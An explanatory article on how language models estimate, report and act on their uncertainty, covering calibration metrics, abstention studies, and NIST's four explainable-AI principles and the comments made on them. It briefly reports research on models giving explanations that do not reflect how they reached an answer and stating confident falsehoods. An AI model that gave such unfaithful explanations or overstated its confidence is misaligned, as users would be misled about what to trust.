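# How language models can recognise and report what they do not know

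## What it means for a language model to know its limits

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, then train it again to answer questions and follow instructions, producing a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These chatbots answer many questions correctly, but their wrong answers sound as fluent and assured as their right ones, so a reader who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which they have been given. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. Many researchers have tried to get models to recognise what they don't know, to express confidence that matches how often they are right, and to explain their answers truthfully.

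For a language model, knowing its limits involves three abilities that can fail separately. The model may have a *signal* of its uncertainty, meaning some quantity inside it or in its output that tends to differ between right and wrong answers. It may *report* that signal by writing "about 60% sure" or by hedging. It may *act* on the signal by declining to answer, asking the user a question or looking something up. For example, a model can have a good signal without reporting it, or write that it is unsure and then answer anyway.

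### Where an answer comes from

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is therefore a product over its $T$ tokens:

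$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

This product is the probability that the model produces that exact string, not the probability that the answer is true. Longer answers tend to have lower products even when they are no less likely to be true. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, so researchers often take the $T$-th root to compare answers of different lengths. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed in *Surface Form Competition* that strings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability, so the most likely string may not be the right answer. Probability is also divided when a question has many right answers. Goloburda, Nakov and Panov (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, give the example of naming a desert animal. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 20 correct animals, each gets 5%, although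 the model is certain to be right. A popular misconception, however, may get a high probability because people write it so often.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence needs to be checked against its results. That confidence can come from token probabilities or from the number or wording the model writes in its answer (its *stated confidence*). In either case, a model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Calibration describes a whole set of answers and doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

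The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

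$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

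Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 50 of its answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% to the other 50, of which 30 are right. The calibration error is $0.5 \times |0.70 - 0.90| + 0.5 \times |0.60 - 0.60| = 0.10$. A right answer has a squared error of 0.01 at 90% confidence and 0.16 at 60%, while a wrong answer has 0.81 at 90% and 0.36 at 60%. The Brier score is the average over all 100 answers, 0.245. For AUROC, pairing each of the 65 right answers with each of the 35 wrong ones gives 2,275 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 700 pairs and ties in 1,125. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is $(700 + 562.5)/2275$, or about 0.555.

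Now take a second model that gives exactly the same answers but writes "65%" after every one.

| Confidence attached | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on one half, 60% on the other | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 65% on everything | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| 70% on one half, 60% on the other | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |

The second model, which always writes 65%, has perfect calibration and a better Brier score than the first, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. The first model's confidence did sort the answers a little, but it was too high on the better half. As the last row shows, relabelling its 90% as 70% removes the whole calibration error and gives the best Brier score of the three. Relabelling can't make the second model's confidence useful in this way, because every answer has the same confidence.

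Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration because it ignores whether confidence scores match how often the model is right. That seems wrong for a user who has to choose which answers to check, but right for software that compares the score with a fixed cut-off. They also warn that ECE changes with the choice of bins. Their main complaint is that hardly anyone outside the specialism measures any of this. They checked the release documents of nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

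### Declining to answer

*Abstention* means declining to answer, for example by writing "I don't know". The simplest policy is to abstain whenever the model's confidence is below a set level, called the *confidence threshold*. With a threshold of 80%, the first model in the example answers 50 questions instead of 100, and its accuracy on those it answers rises from 65% to 70%. It avoids 20 errors but loses 30 right answers. A curve of accuracy against the share of questions declined shows this trade-off at each threshold. A model that always reports 65% confidence will answer either every question or none, whatever the threshold.

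Where the threshold belongs depends on what an error costs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Answering with a probability $c$ of being right then earns $c - (1-c)\lambda$ on average, which is at least zero only when

$$c \geq \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If errors lose no points, as on most tests, it is always better to guess. If each error loses 3 points, the threshold is 75%, and calibration starts to matter. The first model would answer its "90%" questions because they clear the threshold, but it gets only 70% of them right, so it would lose an average of 0.2 points on each.

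### Signal, report and action in experiments

There is decent evidence that models carry a signal of whether their answers are right. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) averages the log-probability of the tokens in an answer and finds that this separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86, even in a model with only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on multiple-choice factual questions. They had to flatten its probabilities a great deal to match its accuracy, so the original probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well despite being poorly calibrated.

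Language models often don't report signs of a problem that can be detected inside them. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced an earlier step with a wrong result. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing text). The probe detected the corrupted step with an AUROC above 0.98. When the researchers asked the models for their confidence, the replies clustered at two values, and the error rates for the two were indistinguishable. Although the probe could detect the bad input, it was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

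Whether a model reports its limits also depends on how the prompt is framed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four leading models on correlations that did not justify a causal conclusion. Under an academic framing, 92% to 100% of responses withheld judgment and gave reasons. When the prompt asked for practical advice on the same evidence, 7% to 18% did. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in 71% to 100% of cases. That request is close to a hint, so the result is little evidence of what models would volunteer, but it rules out a simple lack of ability as the reason for the missing caution.

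When Wang and colleagues raised the stated penalty for an error from 0.1 to 100 points, models still answered nearly every question, including those from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard test on which they were mostly wrong. Every score improved when the researchers instead applied the threshold formula to the models' stated confidence to decide which questions they should answer. Under heavy penalties, the average score of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rose from −0.688 to −0.004, about what it would have got by never answering.

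Kumaran and colleagues, by contrast, found GPT-4o quite willing to abstain. Given the option, it declined 56.6% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, against 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Confidence measured beforehand predicted which questions it would decline, far better than the difficulty of the question did. (The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, which was untrue and presumably pushed the rate up.)

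The two findings are consistent if confidence influences which questions a model declines but the stated stakes barely influence how many. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the effect of stated stakes on 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the stated confidence threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Larger models respond more to the threshold, but only loosely. Moon notes that GPT-4o, in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, declined 47% of questions even when told to answer at anything above 10% confidence. A high abstention rate alone is therefore poor evidence that a model is using its confidence as instructed.

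### True, honest and well explained

An answer can be false without being dishonest. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a system as truthful if it states only what is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Applying the word "belief" to a program is contested, and here it means only what the model's internal evidence supports. If a model names a prime minister who left office after its training text ends, its answer is wrong but honest. A model that invents a date of birth and happens to get it right has not answered honestly, even though the answer is true.

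Knowing one's limits in this sense is mostly a matter of honesty, which is harder to check than truth. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to check it by establishing what a model consistently holds to be true and comparing that with what it asserts, so that a mistaken model is not counted as lying. *Truthful AI* recommends standards of truthfulness instead, partly because training could meet an honesty standard by making a system believe the convenient falsehood. It also points out that a system that believes nothing and states nothing passes all three definitions, so a measure of honesty needs to be paired with a measure of how much the system answers.

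*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws a similar distinction for explanations, between plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. (The US standards institute NIST draws much the same distinction in its four principles of explainable AI, but calls faithfulness "explanation accuracy".) The paper's example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with persuasive reasons that played no part in the prediction. Language models are prone to giving such explanations because they are so good at writing persuasively. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from a forecasting model's prompts. In 23% of the cases where this strongly affected the forecast, the written reasoning did not change.

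### Different reasons for being unsure

A single confidence number doesn't show why a model is unsure, and the remedy depends on the reason. Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three matched questions. One version had a single right answer, so only missing knowledge could make a model unsure. Another had several acceptable answers. The third left out details, so nobody could answer it without asking what the user meant. They tested 16 ways of estimating uncertainty on five models, and on average every method did worse when the other versions were added. Multiple answers hurt stated confidence most, lowering its score from 0.61 to 0.26, where 0 is random ranking and 1 is perfect.

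When a question had several right answers, the models' probability spread across them, so the models appeared not to know answers they did know. When a question was ambiguous, they picked one reading without saying so, almost never asked for clarification, and appeared too confident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class ambiguity as irreducible and recommend abstaining. Goloburda and colleagues make the better case, since asking the user one question can remove the ambiguity. When a model lacks knowledge, it should abstain or search for the facts.

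A model can also make errors without showing any doubt, sometimes even when it has the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first checked that a model consistently answered a question correctly, then changed the prompt until it got the question wrong. They found high-certainty errors of this kind at rates of 9% to 43%. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sort errors by asking the same question in other words. If any rewording produces the right answer, they conclude that the model had the knowledge. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. Their count of confabulations is an upper limit, because a rewording they didn't try might have produced the right answer. They also re-tested 14 published methods for dealing with hallucination and found that the detectors among them flagged openly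 uncertain answers more readily than confident errors.

A falsehood that a model has learned thoroughly would count as a confabulation. The model gives it a high probability, repeats it however the question is worded, and answers in line with what it has learned, so neither reporting its confidence more faithfully nor setting a stricter threshold would catch the error.

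## NIST's four principles of explainable AI and the objections to them

Other organisations borrow definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, although it doesn't regulate AI. In 2020 and 2021 P. Jonathon Phillips, an engineer there, and his colleagues set out four principles for AI systems that explain themselves. The fourth is that a system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. Phillips and his colleagues had in mind systems that match faces, label images or assess loan applications, not chatbots. But the companies and campaign groups that commented on the principles argued about questions that matter just as much for chatbots, such as whether a system can detect its own limits at all and who should act when it does.

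### The principles and the bird classifier

The principles began in face recognition. In *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*, Phillips and Przybocki (2020) imagined a system built to compare faces photographed from the front. It can still compute the similarity of two faces turned to the side, but Phillips and Przybocki thought it should instead refuse and alert its operators, or "punt on the answer".

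NIST published a general version as a draft in August 2020 and a final report in September 2021. In the final version, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ask four things of a system:

- *Explanation*: it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or for the process behind them.
- *Meaningful*: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
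- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- *Knowledge limits*: it operates only under the conditions its designers built it for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so a system that gave nonsensical reasons would meet it. Whether an explanation is meaningful depends on who receives it and why. The report's example is the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" It leaves out nearly everything about the tornado, but anyone can understand it in time to take shelter. An engineer debugging a system would need far more detail.

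Explanation accuracy is separate from whether the answer is right. Phillips and Przybocki describe a system that correctly labels an object on the road as a car. An explanation that the object has two legs and three wings would be obviously wrong. One that cites its size and four wheels would sound plausible, but it would still be inaccurate if the system had really matched the object to a car in its training pictures. A wrong answer can also have an accurate explanation, which would show how the system went wrong.

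Phillips and colleagues illustrate the knowledge limits principle with a system that identifies bird species. The system can reach its limits in two ways. If a user shows it an apple, the picture is outside its domain, and it should reply that it can't find a bird. If a user shows it a blurred photograph of a bird, the picture is inside its domain, but the system's confidence in the most likely species may be below an internal threshold. It should then reply that it has found a bird but that the image is too poor to identify the species.

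Boggs (2020), commenting for the technology contractor Leidos, objected that the blurred photograph shows a limit of information, not of knowledge. His example of a true knowledge limit was a clear photograph of a species the system had never learned. He was right that the cases differ, because a sharper photograph would solve only the first problem. His case is also the hardest of the three to detect, since the photograph is clear and does contain a bird. The final report kept the blurred bird and didn't add the unknown species. Language models face the first problem when a question is ambiguous and the second when they never learned the relevant facts.

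### People as a comparison

Phillips and colleagues also reviewed psychological research on how well people meet the four principles when they explain their own decisions, and found that people do rather badly. Putting reasons into words can make an expert's judgement worse. Juries misunderstand most of the ways forensic scientists present evidence. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. People also can't reliably report which facial features they use to recognise someone.

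People are somewhat better at judging how sure to be. Most people misjudge their ability relative to others (the Dunning-Kruger effect), and experts often predict their own performance poorly. But people often notice their errors without being told. In a replication of the Dunning-Kruger research using face perception, participants' estimates of their own ability were unreliable but did vary with the difficulty of the task. An eyewitness's confidence also predicts accuracy, unless interrogation or a long delay has contaminated it. Phillips and colleagues conclude that people can judge their own accuracy at better than chance. In the terms used for models, human confidence has some discrimination but poor calibration. It also seems to be better evidence than the reasons people give.

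Several commenters disliked the comparison between AI and people. Center for Democracy & Technology (2020), a civil-liberties group, argued that AI should meet a much higher standard of explainability than people do. One of its reasons was that we understand the inner workings of most AI systems better than those of human decisions. That was doubtful for large neural networks even in 2020, though it may have been true of a simple scoring formula. Its stronger reasons were that designers can change a machine in ways nobody can change a person, and that people are less critical of a decision when it comes from a machine.

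Brown (2020), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, drew a more useful distinction between using human performance as a baseline for measuring progress and treating it as an acceptable standard. He asked NIST to include this distinction in the text. The final report acknowledges the disagreement over whether machines must do better than people, without endorsing either position, and still calls human performance "a benchmark with which to compare AI systems". Adding Brown's distinction would have been easy and would have prevented readers from mistaking that benchmark for an acceptable standard.

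### From the draft to the final text

NIST's *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists 54 submissions from banks, insurers, technology companies, researchers and private individuals. ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* reprints the wording they responded to. NIST changed all four principles.

| Principle | August 2020 draft | September 2021 final |
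|---|---|---|
| Explanation | reasons "for all outputs" | reasons "for outputs and/or processes" |
| Meaningful | understandable to "individual users" | understandable to "the intended consumer(s)" |
| Explanation accuracy | reflects the process for generating the output | reflects the reason for the output "and/or" the process |
| Knowledge limits | operates as designed "or" when confident enough | operates as designed "and" when confident enough |

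The smallest change of wording, from "or" to "and", matters most for knowledge limits. Read literally, the draft let a system answer if it was designed for the case or was sufficiently confident in its answer. A bird classifier that was 98% sure an apple was a cardinal could therefore answer "cardinal". The "or" was probably a slip, because elsewhere the draft said systems should identify cases they were not designed for *or* in which their answers were unreliable. A system that declines in either case answers only when both conditions hold.

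NIST appears to have dropped "all outputs" in response to Google (2020), which objected that the draft seemed to require every AI system to explain every output, even a film recommendation that a user could scroll past. Google wanted the requirement to depend on the risk and general descriptions of a system to count as explanations, such as a *model card*, which sets out what a model is for and where it works badly. NIST accepted nearly all of this in the final report, which says that some systems need no explanation, allows an explanation to describe the process instead of the individual output, and uses the model card as an example.

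NIST also accepted several smaller corrections. Boggs and Brown pointed out that a self-driving car acts without anyone asking it a question, and the final definition of "output" includes actions and mentions automated driving. Patrick Hall, of the firm BNH.AI, asked for ways to measure explanation accuracy and named research that the draft had missed. The final report cites one of those papers, which tests an explanation by removing features from the model and measuring how much the probability of the model's classification falls.

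Phillips and colleagues leave knowledge limits out of their review of evaluation methods. They write that they know of only "limited work" on developing and evaluating a system's ability to recognise these limits. Two of the comments had directed them to relevant research. Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), from the company Truera and Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that researchers in statistics and machine learning already studied the question under the name of calibration. Brown proposed a replacement paragraph that cited research on measuring uncertainty, and listed related fields, including the detection of inputs unlike the training data. The final text used neither suggestion, which was a strange omission for a measurement laboratory because the necessary measures already existed.

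The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that advises US government agencies, warned that a missing "not" in the draft reversed the meaning of a sentence about Sandra Wachter and her co-authors, who argue that an explanation can be useful without revealing how a system works. The word is still missing from the final report. *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (2023) presents the draft's wording, including "all outputs" and "or", as NIST's 2021 text.

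### Whether an accurate explanation can be understandable

Google mainly argued that the principles conflict with each other. Its example was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Google argued that no person could understand an explanation that correctly reflected how all those parameters interact, and that computing one for every output would be infeasible. An explanation that people can understand has to simplify, so a strict reader could call it inaccurate.

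*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It measures the complexity $K(f)$ of a model $f$ by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Suppose an explanation $g$ is a simpler model that gives the same output as $f$ for every input. The shortest program for $g$ would then also compute $f$, so $f$ could not be more complex than $g$. It follows that if people can understand only explanations up to some complexity $k_{\text{human}}$, and

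$$K(g) \leq k_{\text{human}} < K(f),$$

then $g$ must differ from $f$ for at least one input. (The paper's version adds a constant to the human limit.) The paper concludes that some proposals for regulation "implicitly demand mathematically impossible standards".

The proof shows that a short explanation can't be right about every input, but not that it is often wrong, or that it is wrong about the answer a particular user is asking about. A customer who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan doesn't need a model of every possible refusal. In its final text, NIST accepts simple explanations that leave out details and asks for flexible measures of accuracy, which largely meets Google's objection. But a developer could use this flexibility to describe a false explanation as a simplified one. An explanation can leave out most of the weights as a simplification, but it is wrong if it names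 a factor that played no part in the answer.

A short explanation can also do well on a test of accuracy. For *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019), Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert built a neural network that labelled tweets as offensive or not, and explained each label by highlighting the four words that mattered most to it. To check the explanations, they deleted all the other words and ran the network again. It gave the same label 98% of the time, compared with 74% when they kept four randomly chosen words instead. The highlighted words don't show how the network combined them, and choosing between two labels is much simpler than writing a paragraph. Still, the test shows that a brief explanation can give true information about a model whose full workings nobody could follow.

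Google added that replacing GPT-3 with a simpler model would reduce accuracy on many tasks. Phillips and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones and should be used for high-stakes decisions where possible. Her argument is good for loan decisions, but nobody has built a readable model that can write and answer questions as GPT-3 did.

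### Accuracy, trust and who is responsible

The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a technology-policy think tank, thought NIST was focusing on the wrong property. It gave the example of two systems that predict rain, one that is right nine times out of ten but gives no reasons, and another that is right seven times out of ten and names the factors behind each forecast. Users might well trust the second system less because it is wrong more often.

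That seems right, but the example leaves out confidence. Suppose the second system marks 40 forecasts in every 100 as confident and gets 38 of those right, along with 32 of the other 60. It is still right 70% of the time overall, but it is right 95% of the time when it marks a forecast as confident, so on those days the user still knows whether to carry an umbrella. A good warning about a forecast's reliability can therefore add a lot, even if the reasons behind the forecast may add little.

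The Center used the trust experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues as evidence. They recruited 327 people, of whom 286 gave usable data, and randomly assigned each to one of nine conditions. Each condition used one of three classifiers, which were 97%, 76% and 3% accurate, and showed faithful highlighting, random highlighting or none. They made the least accurate classifier by training it on reversed labels. Participants labelled 15 tweets themselves, then labelled the same tweets again while seeing the classifier's labels, although the instructions described the tweets only as "very similar".

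The Center reasonably concluded that a classifier's accuracy can matter more for trust than its explanations do. With the 76% accurate classifier, random highlighting lowered trust and faithful highlighting did not. With the 97% accurate classifier, both kinds lowered it. People didn't trust the 3% accurate classifier even with faithful highlighting.

From people's distrust of the 3% classifier, the paper inferred that inaccurate explanations would have trouble misleading users of *highly accurate* systems. An experiment with a terrible classifier can't show that. Participants had also just labelled the same tweets themselves, so they could see when the classifier was wrong, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question usually doesn't know the answer.

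Papenmeier and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire and by counting how often participants changed a correct label to match the classifier's wrong one. On the second measure, higher trust means that participants were misled more often. The 97% classifier gave each participant only one opportunity to make this change, and each condition had about 32 participants, so the behavioural results for accurate systems rest on little data. Participants' reported trust also didn't match their behaviour. This is a reason for caution about surveys such as the one in *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026), whose respondents showed more trust in a tool when it gave explanations.

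The Center's other objection was that only the operator, meaning the organisation that deploys a system, can check whether conditions are suitable and confidence is sufficient. For example, a developer may publish a general algorithm that an agency later uses to screen travellers at a border, and only the agency knows what counts as harm there. The objection is partly right, because the operator usually knows best how much harm an error would do, and so where to set the confidence threshold. But an operator can't inspect every input as it arrives, while the system can at least compute a confidence for each one. It is therefore sensible for the operator to choose the threshold and the system to apply it. With a public chatbot, the developer is often the operator as well.

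NIST seems to have tried to answer this objection by adding, in the introduction to the final report, that the principles "do not pertain to the system's usage during deployment". This is hard to reconcile with a principle about when a system should operate.

### MITRE's dilemma

In *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments*, Hadjimichael (2020) first argued that the fourth principle, knowledge limits, is not a property of an explanation. An explanation can be understandable or accurate, but the fourth principle tells the system to control its own use. He was right, yet a diagram in NIST's final report still presents knowledge limits as one of three properties of explanations. The Center for Democracy & Technology offered a version that does describe a property of explanations, in which an explanation is incomplete unless it indicates whether the input and output are within the system's limits.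 That version requires only a warning, so a system could give the warning and then answer anyway.

Hadjimichael noticed the same gap within the draft. The principle requires a system to *operate* only within its limits, but the draft's conclusion required it only to *express* them. He pointed out that the first requirement is stronger and asked NIST to reconcile the two, but the final report still has both. For a language model, this is the difference between acting on uncertainty and reporting it.

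He then argued that the principle is either impossible to follow or adds nothing to a classifier's probability scores. A classifier trained only on species of birds has no concept of "not a bird", so it "cannot help but find a bird" when shown an apple. Alternatively, it may give every species a low probability, in which case the user can already see that the answer is unreliable.

The arithmetic inside a typical classifier shows what is right about the first half of this. The classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each of $K$ species and converts the scores into probabilities:

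$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, so some bird has to get the highest one, even for an apple. Developers can change this design by adding a category for other objects, or a separate check on whether an input resembles anything in the training data. A language model can already write any sentence, including "I don't know", so the difficulty for a chatbot is getting the model to write that sentence at the right times.

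The same formula undermines the second half of the dilemma. Suppose a classifier knows three bird species and gives them scores of 6, 2 and 1 for a picture of a red apple, perhaps because one of them is red. The first species gets a probability of about 98%. Subtracting 10 from every score, which gives −4, −8 and −9, doesn't change the probabilities, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. A high probability means that one species fits much better than the others, not that any of them fits well, so an unfamiliar object may never produce the low probabilities Hadjimichael expected.

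Brown had made a similar point in words, writing that a probability alone should not be enough to satisfy the principle because it blends several kinds of uncertainty into one number. For example, a classifier's probability may be low because a picture falls between two species it was trained to recognise, or because the picture is unlike anything in its training data.

A score makes the principle redundant only if it is calibrated *and* someone acts on it. An overconfident classifier will clear the threshold when it ought to decline. And good scores don't lead to good decisions by themselves. The models that Wang and colleagues tested had stated confidence good enough to improve their results but didn't act on it, so the principle would still have changed what they did. (Whether users would act on a score is a separate question, and it depends on how they read it.)

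Hyatt (2020) proposed keeping the useful part of Hadjimichael's argument. A system should stay within the conditions it was designed for, and should either answer only when confident or give a well-calibrated estimate of its uncertainty. His example is a prediction with a 50% chance of A, a 25% chance of B and small chances of several others. With a 75% confidence threshold, the system would give no answer. If A and B were diseases with the same treatment, a doctor would have good reason to want the probabilities. For the blurred bird, he suggested that the system list the species the bird could be, with probabilities, and those it could not be.

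NIST didn't adopt this option, and it probably should have. Declining to answer is the better rule when software acts on the answer automatically or when the user can't interpret a probability. An expert who has to decide anyway can use an uncertain answer, as long as the stated uncertainty is accurate.

### What a system can't know about its own use

Brown called knowledge limits "perhaps the most important principle offered in the document", because it is essential to using AI safely. A good argument for that ranking is that a user who receives a clear and accurate explanation of a wrong answer still has to notice the error, whereas a system that declines to answer avoids it. But the principle protects people only from errors that the system has some sign of. Datta and colleagues gave bias as an example of an error without such a sign. A model trained on many prejudiced decisions can reproduce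 the prejudice with high confidence on inputs similar to its training data.

The Center for Democracy & Technology raised a related problem, *fitness for purpose*. Employers use algorithms that assess candidates by traits that correlate with something in the training data. Even when such a system receives the kind of application it was designed for and correctly matches an applicant to previous successful ones with high confidence, the match may reveal little about whether the applicant can do the job, which US law requires such a test to assess. The Center wanted explanations to help people judge whether a tool measures the right thing.

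NIST left this out of the knowledge limits principle. That is defensible if the principle covers only what a system can check for itself, since a system cannot tell from an application form that the employer is asking the wrong question. But somebody has to supply that information, and the general descriptions that Google favoured would be a natural place for it.

Hadjimichael added that people often use tools successfully for purposes their designers never intended. This weakens the "designed for" half of the principle, especially for general-purpose systems. The original version by Phillips and Przybocki may have been better because it limited a system to conditions for which it was designed *and tested*. Later versions dropped the testing requirement. When a developer offers a chatbot for almost any question, limiting it to its intended uses excludes very little, but testing could at least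 show which subjects it handles badly.

### How others have used the principles

NIST's best-known work on AI since then is its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide released in January 2023. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) compared policies on explanation in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. They found that NIST had not carried its earlier thinking consistently into the framework. The framework cites the four principles but explains the terms only coarsely and sets no specific requirements for different users. It covers explainability mainly under one item, Measure 2.9, in the part about evaluating systems.

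Critics also complain that NIST's work on explanation did not lead to enforceable standards. That is a little unfair, because NIST offered its report as a roadmap for future measurement. The inconsistency is a better criticism, because an organisation that follows only the framework could leave evaluating explanations until the system is built.

Others who borrow from NIST tend to leave out the fourth principle, knowledge limits. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* cites the institute as saying that explanations should be meaningful to the user and faithful to the model, which covers two of the principles. *SCITUS* (2026), an adaptation of the framework for Canada, defines "explainable and interpretable" by whether the relevant people can understand a system's logic and outputs. It asks for basic explanations of low-impact decisions and automatic explanations of high-impact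 ones, much as Google wanted. None of its requirements under that heading obliges a system to decline. This may support Hadjimichael's view that the fourth principle never belonged with explanations, but it also means that a system can meet a standard of explainability while guessing.

Some critics now reject explainable AI as a whole. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that research on explanations faces a paradox between accuracy and understandability and relies on several false assumptions, and that better implementation won't solve these problems. The paradox is close to Google's objection and can be answered the same way, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. The criticism applies least to the knowledge limits principle, since a system can decline to answer without explaining how it works.

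In the 2021 report, Phillips and colleagues described a "two-way interaction", in which a person questions a system about its explanation and the system asks questions back. They wrote that, to their knowledge, none existed. This went out of date quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year, and chatbots now routinely answer follow-up questions about their reasons, although those answers may be no more faithful than the original explanation. Chatbots are worse at asking questions back. Goloburda and colleagues found that models faced with an ambiguous question almost never asked what the user meant.

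### The principles applied to one chatbot answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot without web search when the railway station in a small village closed. It replies that the station closed in 1964 because the national railway was shutting unprofitable rural lines at the time. The model had given 1964 a probability of 35% and divided most of the rest among the neighbouring years.

The reply meets the explanation principle because it gives a reason, and the meaningful principle because anyone can follow that reason. Its explanation accuracy is doubtful. The closure of rural lines might explain why the model chose the 1960s, but not why it chose 1964 over 1965. If the model had no record of this station, an accurate explanation would be that it picked the most likely year for a station of that kind. The user can't tell from the reply which explanation is true.

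The first condition of the knowledge limits principle hardly applies, because the developer offers the chatbot for questions of every kind. Compliance therefore depends on the chatbot's confidence. If a wrong date does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the confidence threshold for answering is 75%, and the chatbot should have declined. It had a signal of its uncertainty but neither reported it nor acted on it. It broke the principle even if it was right that the station closed in 1964.

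Under the final wording of NIST's principle, the chatbot should say that it has no reliable date for this station and leave out the year. Under Hyatt's version, it could add that many rural stations closed in the mid-1960s and that 1964 is about a one-in-three guess. If two villages share the name, it should first ask which one the user means. The estimate is worth giving only if the model's 35% is calibrated, which can't be determined from a single answer.

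## Asking a model how likely it is to be right

The most direct way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask it to judge an answer it has already given, or to predict from the question alone whether it will answer correctly. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested both methods at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They mostly used models that had been trained to continue text but not trained further as chatbots. The models ranged from 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

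The researchers started with multiple-choice questions, where the model only had to write the letter of an option. The largest model's probabilities for the letters matched its accuracy well, even on questions built around popular misconceptions. But a model can do this by comparing the options with each other, without knowing whether any of them is right. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, because the model chose that option too rarely.

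### P(True): judging an answer already given

Kadavath and colleagues therefore asked about one answer at a time. The model first answers a question. The researchers then paste its answer into a second prompt and ask the model whether it is "(A) True" or "(B) False". *P(True)* is the token probability the model gives to "(A)", not a number the model writes, and it needs no extra training.

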